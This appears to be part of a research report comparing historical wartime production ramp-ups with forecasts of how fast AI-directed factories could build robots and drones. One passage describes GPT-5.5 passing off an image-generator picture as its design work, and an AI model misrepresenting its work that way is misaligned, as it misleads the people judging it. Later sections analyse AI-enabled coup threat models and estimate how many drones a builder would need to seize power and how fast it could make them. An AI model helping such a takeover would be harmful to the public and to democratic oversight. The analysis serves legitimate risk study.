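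American submarine yards have improved since then, but AI may have had little to do with it. Gossrow (2026) reports in *U.S. Submarine Industrial Base Cuts Delays by 40%* that submarine maintenance delays totalled 1,400 days in the 2024 financial year, 800 in 2025 and 500 in 2026. The larger drop came before the Navy signed the ShipOS contract. Vice Admiral Rob Gaucher, who runs the submarine programmes, credited stocks of spare parts, quicker funding and fewer separate contracts. Officials also cut supplier certification times by up to 60 per cent in some areas. Slow certification can delay production just as a shortage of machines can, and the Navy could speed it up by changing its own rules.

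Work on submarine construction rose from 22 million hours in 2025 to nearly 29 million in 2026. The yards were busier, but this doesn't show that each submarine needed less time. Public results for AI planning in weapons factories are even scarcer. The Navy is also considering using AI to help design its next attack submarine, but it does not expect to buy the first one before 2040, according to Shephard's *US Navy weighs “Super Intelligence” role in designing a quieter SSN(X)*.

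### How well AI does design work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 freelance projects that had taken professionals an average of 29 hours each. Human judges compared the AI's work with the professional's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. By July 2026 the best score was 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and in November Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a score of 41.3 per cent for that model.

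The index includes some engineering, but little that resembles preparing a weapons factory. Computer-aided design (CAD) and architecture are among the seven largest of its 23 categories. But *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes the tasks as mostly having visual outputs, such as a 3D model and animations of a set of earbuds. The CAD example that the Center for AI Safety published is an engagement ring. A client can judge a ring largely from pictures, but engineers have to press metal with a die to find out whether it works.

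Checking the AI's work is also difficult. In the July tests, the AI model GPT-5.5 submitted a convincing picture of a redesigned bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and its actual 3D model was malformed. An automated judge accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted only 6.25 per cent. A factory that relied on a similar automated check could order expensive tools for parts that did not fit. Newer models may check better, but Brand and Burnham expect people to spend more of their time on planning and verification as AI does more of the execution.

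The latest score gives a rough value for s. Suppose AI did 41.3 per cent of a factory's design work instantly and people did the other 58.7 per cent at their usual speed. Then s would be 1.7, and with p at a third, a 24-month conversion would take 20.7 months.

This is only an illustration, because AI drafts could help people with the remaining tasks, while checking would take extra time. It may also soon be out of date, since the best score has risen from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent in 13 months. At a success rate of 90 per cent, s would be 10.

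### Human workers under AI direction

So far, the physical share of the lead time has stayed fixed. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) that AI could speed up physical work as well, even before capable robots are common. Workers would wear cameras and microphones so that AI could observe and advise them as they worked. AI would also use this data to improve whole factories, and would coordinate large projects by tracking everyone's progress.

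Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold, in three ways:

- AI advice would bring ordinary workers closer to the best, who produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average in the same firm. They count this as a doubling.
- Better planning would bring ordinary firms up to the level of the top ones, which are about three times as productive as the average.
- People whose office jobs AI had taken over would move into manual work, which could double the number of workers.

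These factors multiply to 12, which Forethought rounds to about 10. It calls the paper a rough research note and doesn't say when the gain would come, only that the change could in principle happen quite quickly if people and regulators adapt.

The estimate probably counts some gains twice. Leading firms are productive partly because they employ better workers and own better machines, and AI advice would not give other firms those machines. American aircraft makers raised output tenfold within a few years in the Second World War, but mainly by taking workers and materials from the rest of the economy. Their output per worker rose less than threefold, even with new factories and very long production runs. A tenfold rise in output across the whole economy would be much harder.

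An obvious objection is that tools would run short, since twice as many workers need more machines and floor space. Forethought accepts that a new factory currently takes one to two years to build, but replies that existing plants can switch to whatever is most urgent in the meantime. Detroit's experience suggests that such a switch also takes time when the new product needs special machinery.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, is similarly optimistic about the long run but expects a slower start. He assumes that AI can do all human work, including physical work using robots, and calculates growth from US government data on what each industry buys from the others. He finds that total output would still take several years to double because machine tools would be scarce.

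Binder's estimate is hard to reconcile with Davidson and Hadshar's quick tenfold gain, but the two rest on different assumptions. Binder keeps production methods as they were in 2017, while most of Davidson and Hadshar's gain comes from better methods. They therefore disagree mainly about how much more an existing factory could produce if someone ran it perfectly.

On materials, Binder replies that mining is only about 1 per cent of output, so even a large rise in its costs would barely slow growth. That is reasonable for a national economy over several years, but it applies less to a drone maker who needs magnets this spring, because the supplier may be sold out or its government may have banned the export. In 2024, Ukrainian companies struggled to get Chinese motors even though they had the money to buy them.

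Trial and error is harder to avoid. Engineers can't fully predict from a drawing how a new alloy will behave in a press or how a drone will fly under jamming, so they have to build and test it. Ford went through this with steel dies and aluminium parts. AI could reduce the number of trials by simulating them first, and data from workers' cameras could help it find the cause of a fault sooner. But the speed of the machinery would still determine how long each remaining trial takes.

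Binder's more general reply is that if AI could not do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could take it over, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This argument holds for the amount of labour but not for delay. Twenty times as many people could run more tests at once, but they could not shorten a 500-hour endurance test or make a casting cool faster.

There is little direct evidence yet on AI-directed manual work. DefenseScoop reports that officials have described ShipOS as "software Iron Man suits" for shipyard workers, but the savings the Navy has reported come from planning and paperwork. The best evidence that physical work can go faster doesn't involve AI. Denain and Rivière estimate that a robot factory can be built in China in less than half the time it takes in most Western countries, and experienced builders and nearby suppliers presumably explain much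 of that difference.

If AI-directed crews did the physical work r times as fast, the formula would become

T′ = T[(1 − p)/r + p/s]

If design and planning take up a third of the 24-month conversion (p = 1/3) and become 10 times faster (s = 10), doubling the speed of physical work as well (r = 2) would cut the total from 16.8 months to 8.8. Doubling the speed of physical work alone would cut the original 24 months to 16, the same as making design and planning instantaneous.

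## What the cases share and where they differ

The countries studied here took from eight months to nine years to get a first unit out of a factory. Growth in output after that varied much less. The times in the table start at the decision to produce, except for Ukraine's, which starts at the Russian invasion of February 2022.

| Case | Starting base | Time to first unit | Time to mass output | Best annual multiplier | State powers used | Quality of the data |
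|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British aircraft, 1935–40 | 893 a year | 1–2 years or slightly more at new plants | Over 4 years for the shadow engine group | 2.8 (1939) | State-funded plants; emergency powers from May 1940 | Good |
| German aircraft, 1933–39 | 368 a year, none combat types | About 1 year for combat types | Over 6 years to 8,000 a year | 5.3 (1934), then at most 1.6 | Control of firms, imports, labour and prices | Fair |
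| American aircraft, 1940–44 | 6,028 a year | 19 months at Willow Run | 27 months to a rate of 50,000 a year | 3.2 (1941) | State-owned plants, compulsory orders, ban on civilian cars | Very good |
| Chrysler tanks, 1940–44 | None | 8 months | 28 months to peak | 6.9 (1942, after half a year's output) | State-owned plant | Good |
| Iranian missiles and drones | A few imported Scuds | About 9 years to a production line for the Scud copy | Unknown | Unknown | State ownership | Poor |
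| Russian Gerans, since 2022 | None | 8 months, from kits | 13 months to regular production | About 3.7 (2024–25) | State orders, pressure on managers | Poor to fair |
| Ukrainian drones, since 2022 | 3,000–5,000 a year | Not recorded | Under 2 years to 800,000 a year | 160–270 (2023), then 2.75 | Tax relief, state purchases | Fair |
| American shells, since 2022 | 14,000 a month | Already in production | Target of 100,000 a month missed after 4 years | 2.0 (2023) | Mainly contracts | Good |

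Excluding years that began with almost no output, the best annual multipliers range from 1.6 to about 3.7. The highest, for the Geran, is the least certain because it compares drones launched in 2024 with estimated capacity in 2025.

A Geran is far simpler than a B-24, and Russia made its first Geran in less than half the time Ford needed for its first bomber. Yet Geran output has not grown much faster than American aircraft output did in 1941. Simplicity seems to shorten the wait for the first unit more than it raises the growth rate afterwards, probably because any manufacturer expanding this fast has to keep finding workers and suppliers. The American aircraft industry grew from at most 100,000 workers in January 1940 to about 2.1 million in late 1943, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wartime Development of the Aircraft Industry* (1944).

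Statements officials make during a build-up are less reliable than totals compiled later. In November 1937 Sir Thomas Inskip, the British minister for the coordination of defence, told Parliament that the shadow engine factories had come into production with very satisfactory results, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 11 November 1937 vol 328 c1876W* (1937). Seven months later they had delivered 72 engines. Most figures for Russian, Ukrainian and Iranian drones are statements of this kind.

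### Epoch AI's comparison of demand shocks

Denain and Rivière asked how fast robot production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They compared the annual multiplier before and after a sudden jump in demand for six products. Acceleration is the ratio of the two multipliers.

| Product | Multiplier before | Multiplier after | Doubling time after | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
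| American fighters, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 8 months | 2.2 |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 6 months | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 13 months | 1.4 |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1.0 | 4.65 | 5 months | About 4.65 |
| FPV drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 30 months | 1.2 |
| American and EU shells, war in Ukraine | About 1.0 | 1.7 | 16 months | About 1.7 |

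Their range of 1.4 to 2.2 times covers the most comparable cases, and they find that industries can keep up the faster rate for years while demand lasts.

They then apply this range to robots. Output of quadrupeds, or four-legged robots, has been doubling every 10 months, which is an annual multiplier of

g = 2^(12/10) ≈ 2.3

A demand shock would raise it to between

2.3 × 1.4 ≈ 3.2 and 2.3 × 2.2 ≈ 5.1

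and output would then double every

12 × ln 2 / ln 5.1 ≈ 5 months to 12 × ln 2 / ln 3.2 ≈ 7 months

Denain and Rivière give a range of 5 to 8 months, slightly wider than the range from the arithmetic. For slower-growing products such as drones, robotic arms and robot vacuum cleaners, they expect output to double every 10 to 16 months.

This calculation assumes that a shock gives a fast-growing industry the same proportional boost as a slow one. American tank production gives this some support, since it was already growing 2.57-fold a year and still accelerated by 1.7 times. But that is only one case, and an industry already short of workers and parts may have less room to speed up.

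### How well the range holds up

The range of 1.4 to 2.2 leaves out the highest and lowest of the six results. Including them would make the forecast much less precise. Quadruped output would double every three and a half months if it accelerated as much as synthetic rubber output did, and every eight months if it accelerated as much as worldwide drone output did.

A good reason to leave out rubber is that its production started near zero. The Polymer Science Learning Center gives American output of the main type, GR-S, as 3,721 tons in 1942, 182,259 in 1943, 670,268 in 1944 and 756,042 in 1945. Output grew by factors of 49, 3.7 and 1.1 in successive years, so an average of 4.65 describes none of them well. But humanoid robots are also starting from a very small base, so rubber may be a better guide to their first few years than fighters or tanks.

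The worldwide drone figure is misleading for a different reason. Denain and Rivière label it FPV drones, but its growth rate is close to the one they report for all drones, whose output doubled every 33 months. Output in one country can grow much faster than the worldwide average. Ukraine's drone output grew fivefold from 2023 to 2025, or 2.2-fold a year. Dividing that by the pre-war worldwide rate of 1.11 gives an acceleration of 2.0, well inside the range.

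The result also depends on the years chosen. *Aircraft and Equipment* lists 1,689 American fighters for 1940, 4,421 for 1941, 10,780 for 1942, 24,005 for 1943 and 38,895 for 1944. The highest annual multiplier is 2.6 and the average is 2.2. Both are below the 2.8 that Denain and Rivière use, presumably because they started from an earlier year. Using the average of 2.2 would cut the acceleration for fighters from 2.2 to about 1.8 and lower the top of the range.

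British aircraft production, which is not among the six cases, offers a separate check. Hansard's *Output statistics* has annual totals that Sir Stafford Cripps, the minister of aircraft production, gave Parliament during the war:

| Period | Average annual multiplier | Acceleration over 1936–38 |
|---|---|---|
| 1936–38 | 1.24 | – |
| 1938–40 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| 1938–43 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The British figures fit the range over two years but fall below it over five. From 1940 to 1943, output grew only 1.2-fold a year. Cripps warned that the mix of aircraft changed from year to year, and the aircraft count understates later growth because Britain was building more heavy bombers. Even so, a forecast that applies the early growth rate for three years or more is probably too high.

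The table is also limited to industries whose output rose after the shock. German aircraft output stalled in 1937 and 1938 although the air force wanted more, and American shell output stopped growing for at least a year and a half while the Army was still far below its target. The American stall does not show in the table because the shell row combines American and European output. The range is therefore a fair guide to the first two years of an expansion that goes well, but it is little help in estimating how often expansions go badly.

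### Factories, components and drones in 2030

Faster growth cannot begin until there are factories to support it. A new factory usually takes 10 to 12 months to build in China, though Denain and Rivière think 6 to 9 is possible there if money is not a constraint. In most Western countries it takes two years or more. One of their main reference points is Tesla's Shanghai plant, which went from groundbreaking to trial car production in eight months. But trial production is closer to making a first unit than to reaching planned output. Their estimate of 6 to 10 months to refit an American car plant is also optimistic for a new product, since the plant in their example will go on making cars.

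Legged robots also need reducers, precision gears that trade a motor's speed for turning force. The world currently makes enough reducers for about 750,000 quadrupeds or 500,000 humanoids a year. If a shock came at the end of 2027, when quadruped output might be around 500,000 a year, the historical range would imply 15 to 60 million a year by the end of 2030. After allowing for factories and reducers, Denain and Rivière lower this to 8 to 15 million.

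Drones can expand sooner because they depend less on purpose-built factories. The main component that might run short is propellers, and possibly chips. From about 16 million drones of all kinds in 2025, Denain and Rivière forecast these annual rates for the end of 2030, again assuming a shock at the end of 2027:

| Drones a year, worldwide | Their judgement | Annual multiplier needed, 2027–2030 |
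|---|---|---|
| 100–200 million | Achievable | 1.6–2.0 |
| 300–500 million | Ambitious but physically plausible | 2.2–2.7 |
| 1 billion | Hard to reach | 3.4 |

The multipliers are based on output reaching about 26 million in 2027 on the current trend. Ukraine's output grew about 1.8-fold in 2025, so even the lowest forecast would require world output to grow at roughly Ukraine's rate for three years. Ukraine could import most of its motors and cameras, but the world as a whole has to make its own. The forecast also assumes that people manage the expansion, and mostly leaves out robots that help build other robots.

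### What made production fast

No case isolates a single cause, so any ranking of causes is a judgement. This report ranks them by how many cases they mattered in and how well they explain why similar efforts had different results.

| Rank | Cause | Evidence for it | Case against the simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prior base | The Kharkov tank plant passed its old output about six months after moving east | Ukraine had about 7 drone makers in 2022 and built 800,000 drones the next year |
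| 2 | Simple product | Ukrainians could assemble FPV drones at a kitchen table | A shell is simple, yet American output is far below target |
| 3 | Early orders | British and French orders may have brought the American aircraft peak forward by a year | Castle Bromwich had a two-year start and delivered almost nothing |
| 4 | Assured demand | British engine makers slowed down while they waited for the next order | German aircraft output stalled in 1937–38 while military spending rose |
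| 5 | Foreign parts | Chinese engines let Russia expand beyond what Iran could supply | American aircraft output tripled in 1941 with mostly domestic parts |
| 6 | Command powers | Detroit converted fully only after the government banned civilian cars | Ukraine reached millions of drones mostly by paying private firms |
| 7 | Safety from attack | Iran's missile output was about half its pre-war rate months after the bombing | German aircraft output peaked in 1944 under heavy bombing |

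The prior industrial base comes first because it includes finished designs, trained staff and suppliers as well as factories, and these take the longest to replace. *The World War II U.S. Rubber Famine* (Field 2025) finds that American manufacturing productivity fell sharply between 1941 and 1945, mainly because firms switched to making unfamiliar goods.

A related industry can also serve as a base. Synthetic rubber required butadiene, a gas that American companies had little experience making. Standard Oil of New Jersey planned to make it from petroleum by an untested process, but it could also be made from alcohol, which whiskey distillers already produced. Field reports that plants using alcohol had supplied about three-quarters of the country's butadiene by the end of June 1944. The three largest petroleum plants did not start until 1944.

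The rubber programme also shows how late orders delay production. In September 1940 officials warned Roosevelt that the plants would take 18 months to build. Jesse Jones, who controlled federal lending, cancelled the programme in February 1941 because he did not want to spend public money on expensive plants without an emergency. He later allowed a smaller one, but when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor nobody had started building a butadiene plant. The first opened in February 1943. Denain and Rivière say the rubber industry took four years to build under wartime urgency, but by Field's account more than a year of that was hesitation.

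An early order starts the work sooner, while assured demand gives a company reason to buy machines that will take several years to pay for themselves. Neither removes a physical shortage, such as Germany's lack of imported materials in 1937 and 1938.

Ukraine appears to be an exception to the first rule largely because it used foreign parts, and so drew on China's industrial base. Relying on foreign supplies is dangerous because they can be cut off. Japan's conquests in early 1942 deprived the United States of 97 per cent of its natural rubber. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) warns that mass-producing American drones would require alternatives to Chinese components, and that these alternatives do not yet exist.

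Command powers rank low because their main use is to overcome companies' preference for civilian business. That preference was a serious obstacle in Detroit in 1941, but it hardly mattered for Ukrainian start-ups that existed only to make drones, or for General Dynamics, which already made shells.

Safety from attack is the hardest cause to judge, because nobody knows how much a bombed country would have made without the bombing. German factories built 15,288 aircraft in 1942, 25,094 in 1943 and 39,275 in 1944, according to figures reproduced by the HyperWar Foundation. Bombing did not stop this growth, even allowing for the shift to small fighters, but it may have held output well below what the firms' added plant and workers could have produced.

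## How long it would take to build AI-directed force

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could make a private army practical. Today, they write, building a military force takes many people a long time, so others would notice a private army and shut it down well before it could challenge a national one. They think advanced AI could remove both obstacles. A project with far better AI than its rivals could do more weapons research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade. If AI could also do the physical work, the project could make the weapons without employees who might report it.

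Davidson and his co-authors describe several ways to seize power with military AI. Only build-out, in which the plotters build their own force, works even if the state has not already given its forces autonomous weapons. A head of state or a general might abuse procurement rules to equip a personal guard. A company might come to dominate ordinary industry and switch its factories to making weapons only when challenged. In their example, an AI company earns trillions of dollars and fills its factories with general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive has the robots make a vast number of tiny drones, which attack key officials and then patrol the capital.

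Most of the building in this example is open and legal, and only the last step is secret. This makes the example more plausible than a hidden arms factory, but it assumes that the company already has its robots. Until someone has manufactured robots in large numbers, the physical work requires employees and suppliers, who could reveal the plan.

Davidson is less sure about a smaller, hidden version. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a 2025 podcast interview, he imagines a leader setting up automated factories inside a military research project and quickly making advanced drones. He says it is unclear whether this would work, because it depends heavily on what superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) could do with a small amount of physical equipment.

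### The case against a fast, secret build-out

Sceptics reply that better planning does not remove the need for plants, parts and workers. According to Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, they expect computing power and other limits to slow AI progress itself, and regulations and the time needed to build factories to slow its effects on the economy. If both kinds of bottleneck are real, AI would take decades to transform industry.

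The wartime cases support the sceptics on factories. New plants usually took a year or two to deliver anything, even when a government was paying for the weapons and wanted them urgently. Large plants are also hard to hide. Willow Run employed more than 42,000 people at its peak, and analysts looked for parked cars in satellite images to help work out when Alabuga's halls came into use.

A state that noticed a private build-out could order suppliers to serve other customers first, or it could occupy the factory, so it would not have to outproduce the builder. American troops took over an aircraft plant in 1941 to end a strike, and a government that suspected a coup would have a much stronger reason to act.

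A force also has to be able to use its weapons. The Carnegie Endowment argues that a major war with a country like China would reduce most, but not all, of the barriers to military AI in the United States. To use autonomous drones fully, the armed forces would have to redesign their doctrine, training and supply lines. A private group would have to do the same work without an army to practise with, although AI good enough to run the force might also do much of this planning.

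In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate when AI systems could maintain and expand their own factories, mines and power plants. Lee, who argues the sceptical case, expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a working humanoid prototype, with all the abilities of a human body, to 100 million or a billion affordable robots that are easy to repair. He does not think such a prototype exists yet.

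Lee's main evidence is the slow spread of simpler machines. Six years before the debate, he saw a company's delivery robots working well on a university campus and expected them to be everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee suspects that repairs, human labour and thin profit margins held them back. He also points to tacit knowledge, the know-how that workers never write down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants.

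Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluator METR, thinks software limits today's robots more than their bodies do. If she is right, better AI would make existing designs useful, and the growth in production would already have begun. She also expects companies to train AI on factory workers' unwritten skills, because automating those skills would be profitable.

B-24 production partly supports Lee's argument about tacit knowledge, since Consolidated's mechanics knew things that its drawings left out. But his estimate of 10 to 20 years is for a civilian industry whose robots have to be profitable. Lee worries that a robot that breaks down after a week would never sell. A group planning to seize a capital might need only a few thousand robots for a week.

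### Forecasts that use the Second World War as a yardstick

Several forecasts of robot production cite how quickly car companies switched to making weapons in the 1940s. In *How quickly could robots scale up?* (January 2025), the writer Benjamin Todd estimated how many robots the world's car plants could make. The plants produce about 90 million cars a year, which weigh about 1,500 kilograms each and 135 billion kilograms in total. A humanoid robot weighs about 80 kilograms, so if the plants could make half as much weight in robots as in cars, they would produce about 840 million robots a year, or roughly a billion. Todd thinks this could happen in under five years, though it could also take much longer. Without the car plants, reaching a billion a year by doubling output annually from 10,000 robots would take 17 years.

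Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has made two guesses that he calls wild. If people came to see humanoid robots as the key to winning another world war, he would expect output to grow about tenfold a year and reach a billion robots annually after five years. If superintelligence directed the work and governments waived their rules, he thinks reaching that rate would take about one year.

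*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes a more detailed scenario. In it, AI becomes superintelligent at the end of 2027 and persuades the American and Chinese governments to begin a military build-up. Both create special economic zones where AI does the planning and ordinary regulations do not apply. High pay draws in workers, who follow the AI's instructions through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of 2028, the zones are making a million new robots a month.

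The table turns these forecasts into annual multipliers. Lee's row starts from Denain and Rivière's estimate that the world made 16,000 humanoids in 2025. The *AI 2027* row starts from their projection of about 200,000 humanoids and 500,000 quadrupeds a year at the end of 2027.

| Forecast | Growth | Time | Annual multiplier needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Todd, with car plants | 10,000 to 1 billion a year | 5 years | 10 |
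| Todd, without car plants | 10,000 to 1 billion a year | 17 years | 2 |
| Kokotajlo, with superintelligence | 10,000 to 1 billion a year | About 1 year | 100,000 |
| *AI 2027* | 700,000 to 12 million a year | 1 year | 17 |
| Lee | From 16,000 a year to a total of 100 million–1 billion | 10–20 years | 1.5–3.0 |

No wartime industry came close to growing tenfold a year for five years. The American wartime industries in Denain and Rivière's comparison grew 2.8- to 4.65-fold a year, and the fastest, synthetic rubber, started from almost nothing. The United States built about 96,000 aircraft in 1944, whereas tenfold annual growth from 1940 would have brought production to 60 million that year.

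That comparison is a little unfair to Todd, whose forecast assumes the conversion of a huge existing industry. American car companies finished most of their conversion within five months of stopping car production, and their plants typically reached full operation in about two years. So five years is a reasonable time for car makers to learn to assemble something new.

The parts are a bigger problem. A commenter on Todd's essay objected that factories are rarely the bottleneck, because each one depends on several layers of suppliers, and that robot joints need far more precision than cars. The commenter expected the expansion to take 20 years. Denain and Rivière are less worried about precision, since factories can make reducers, the gearboxes in a robot's joints, without the clean rooms that chips need. But making a billion humanoids a year would take about 2,000 times as many reducers as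 the world now makes. To reach that in five years, reducer output would have to grow about 4.6-fold every year. Synthetic rubber output grew that fast on average during the war, but mostly in the first two years.

Denain and Rivière's own forecast, which assumes human managers, is far lower. They think that if demand jumped at the end of 2027, the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

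Whether *AI 2027*'s figure of a million robots a month is plausible also depends on what counts as a robot. The world already makes about 33 million wheeled robots a year, mostly vacuum cleaners. If the scenario means legged robots, output would have to grow 17-fold in a year, several times faster than any of the averages above. After that, the scenario assumes slower growth. *AI 2027* estimates that a fully automated robot economy would double in about a year, partly because a modern car factory makes its own weight in cars in less time than that. It also warns that its forecasts become much less certain after 2026.

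Kokotajlo's one-year forecast implies output doubling about every 22 days. Even in China, building a new factory would take at least half of that year, so most of the robots would have to come from existing plants, unless superintelligence could build factories much faster. Todd guesses superintelligence could make the expansion 2 to 10 times as fast as any in the past.

At wartime growth of 2.8 to 4.65 times a year, going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take about 7.5 to 11 years. If AI made everything five times as fast, it would take 1.5 to 2.2 years, not far from Kokotajlo's estimate. So these forecasts depend much more on how far AI can speed up physical work than on the choice of wartime industry, and that speedup can't be estimated from wartime data.

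Bank of America forecasts slower growth, with three billion humanoid robots in use by 2060 (Lichtenberg 2026, *More people will own a humanoid robot than a car by 2060*). To reach that number, production would need to grow only about 40% a year from its 2025 level, if none of the robots wore out.

### A formula for the time to build a force

The time needed to build a force depends on four quantities. L is the lead time in years from the decision until production is running at a starting rate of r units a year. The annual multiplier is g, and N is the number of units the builder wants. If output grows continuously, with k = ln g, then t years after production starts the total number made is

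total = r(e^(kt) − 1)/k

Setting the total equal to N, solving for t and adding the lead time gives

T = L + ln(1 + kN/r)/k

Suppose someone wants a million drones and can match the 2.75-fold growth that Ukraine achieved in 2024, so that k is about 1.01. Starting from 100,000 a year,

T = L + ln(1 + 10.1)/1.01 ≈ L + 2.4 years

Starting from a million a year,

T = L + ln(1 + 1.01)/1.01 ≈ L + 0.7 years

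The table gives the time after L for other cases, all with g = 2.75:

| Starting rate | 5,000 units | 100,000 units | 1 million units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 a year | 1.8 years | 4.6 years | 6.8 years |
| 10,000 a year | 5 months | 2.4 years | 4.6 years |
| 100,000 a year | 18 days | 8 months | 2.4 years |
| 1 million a year | 2 days | 5 weeks | 8 months |

Starting with a large industry shortens the time more than very fast growth does. Building a million drones from a starting output of 100,000 a year takes 2.4 years if output grows 2.75-fold each year, and 1.4 years if it grows tenfold, which is Todd's figure. Starting at a million a year takes 0.7 years, even with 2.75-fold growth.

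The formula underestimates build times over longer periods because growth usually slows. American factories were making about 10,000 military aircraft a year at the end of 1940, and output grew 3.2-fold in 1941. At that growth rate, the formula predicts that they would build 100,000 more aircraft by early March 1943 and 200,000 more by September 1943, both counted from the end of 1940. They reached those totals in about June 1943 and June 1944. The error grew from three months to more than eight as growth slowed.

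### Three kinds of builder

Any estimate for a particular builder depends on assumptions about L, r and g. The assumptions below are for small attack drones that AI can operate, and they exclude the time needed to develop the AI.

| Builder | L | r | g | 5,000 drones | 100,000 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government with command powers | 1 year | 100,000 | 2.75 | 1.0 year | 1.7 years | 3.4 years |
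| Large manufacturer, working openly | 2 years | 100,000 | 2.75 | 2.0 years | 2.7 years | 4.4 years |
| Small group, working in secret | 1 year | 1,000 | 1.5 | 3.7 years | 10 years | 16 years |

The government's lead time is close to the 13 months Russia took to reach regular production of the Geran. Russia is the best match for this row because it had a finished design, an empty factory and a state budget. Russia's starting rate was much lower than 100,000 a year, but a Geran is much larger than an FPV drone. The American aircraft programme is the best-documented example of how such growth in production slows.

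Some governments could move much faster because they already have the industry. Ukraine makes eight million FPV drones a year, or a million about every six and a half weeks. Those drones need human pilots, so an AI-directed force would also need software and perhaps extra electronics. Building the airframes and motors would not be the main delay.

A government could build its drone factories openly by citing a foreign threat, and conceal only whom the drones would obey. A leader who already controls the state may not need new weapons to remove domestic opponents, as was the case in Germany in 1933.

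The manufacturer's two-year lead time is based on the American car industry, where converting an engine plant took about 23 months on average. Ford and Chrysler are the obvious comparisons, and Fire Point is a more recent one. It went from nothing to making about 100 long-range drones a day in roughly three years. An established drone maker could skip the lead time. SkyFall makes 123,000 drones a month, so it could make a million in about eight months without any growth.

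All of these companies supplied governments, and none kept its output for its own use. Davidson told AXRP that he knew of no arms maker that had staged a coup. He suggested that one reason is that arms makers need soldiers to use their weapons, and soldiers are generally loyal to the law. Another is that several companies supply any large army, so they would have to conspire with each other. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and a single dominant AI developer might not need to conspire with other companies.

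Another reason is that a weapons company delivers what it makes to its customers. If it stockpiled armed drones that nobody had ordered, its employees and its government would ask why. A company that made robots or delivery drones for civilian customers would face fewer questions until it started arming them.

No historical case matches the company in *AI-Enabled Coups*, which would combine a very high starting production rate with a short lead time. GM and Ventec shipped ventilators about four weeks after announcing their partnership, because the design was finished and the work suited the plant. If a company could switch to armed drones in a month and start at a rate of a million a year, it would have 100,000 after about two months.

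But it would also need warheads or some other weapon, which a supplier of motors or batteries does not make. American shell production shows that even a government can find it hard to make more explosives. If any of the company's robots or drones could serve as weapons without modification, the factory's speed would matter less, because the company could use what it had already built. Strictly speaking, that would be taking over an existing force rather than building one.

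The numbers for the small secret group are guesses. A starting rate of 1,000 drones a year is about 20 a week, which a workshop could manage. The multiplier is low because each new supplier or worker might expose the group. At Ukraine's multiplier of 2.75, the group would have 5,000 drones after 2.8 years and a million after almost eight, but Ukraine's workshops grew that fast with public donations, state orders and open imports.

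A wealthy group could probably afford the drones, since a million basic FPVs at $400 each cost $400 million. Building them in secret would be harder. The closest example of secret purchasing on a large scale is Iran, a state that was protecting factories on its own territory. Ukraine secretly moved 117 FPVs into Russia in Operation Spiderweb, but that was an intelligence operation by a government with a large drone industry. There is no known case of a private group building thousands of armed drones or robots unnoticed, though a group that did so and never used them might not appear in the record.

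Superintelligence could change this row more than the others. If AI could run a hidden factory without staff and design weapons that needed few purchased parts, both r and g could be much higher. The wartime cases and the drone programmes can't show whether AI could do this.

### How many units a coup would need

*AI-Enabled Coups* points out that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when they could stop other forces from intervening. A battalion usually has several hundred soldiers, so a few battalions would be a few thousand people. If 5,000 machines could do the same job, most of the difference between the estimates above would come from lead time. A manufacturer with a finished design and a suitable plant might need weeks, while one starting from scratch might need two years.

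Davidson suggests that control of about a tenth of an army could be enough if the rest did nothing. For Germany, a tenth would have been 10,000 soldiers in 1933 and 370,000 of the force it mobilised in 1939. If production started at 100,000 drones a year and grew by Ukraine's multiplier, it would take about five weeks to make 10,000 drones and a year and a half to make 370,000.

A small force can succeed in a coup largely because of what other soldiers believe. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers want to be on the winning side and to avoid fighting one another. Plotters therefore seize radio stations and important buildings to make it look as if they have already won. A tenth of the army can create that impression, because the rest may assume that many of their colleagues are involved.

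Drones from a private factory would send a weaker signal. Soldiers might see them as an outside attack and fight back, and the builder would then need enough machines to win. Yevgeny Prigozhin's 2023 march on Moscow is a partial comparison. His mercenaries were armed and experienced, but he gave up before reaching the capital.

If the army did fight, a builder that used drones as fast as Ukraine makes them would use up a million in about six and a half weeks. To fight longer, the builder would need to keep making drones at a factory whose location the army would probably know.

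The kind of machine matters as much as the number. An FPV drone can kill an official or destroy a vehicle, but it cannot guard a building for a week or arrest anyone. Legged robots might eventually do both. A builder that somehow obtained the world's entire output of humanoids would have 5,000 in about three and a half months, 100,000 in two years and a million in about four. This assumes that output starts at 16,000 a year and grows 2.75-fold annually. In April 2026 Denain and Rivière judged that most humanoids could not yet do much useful work.

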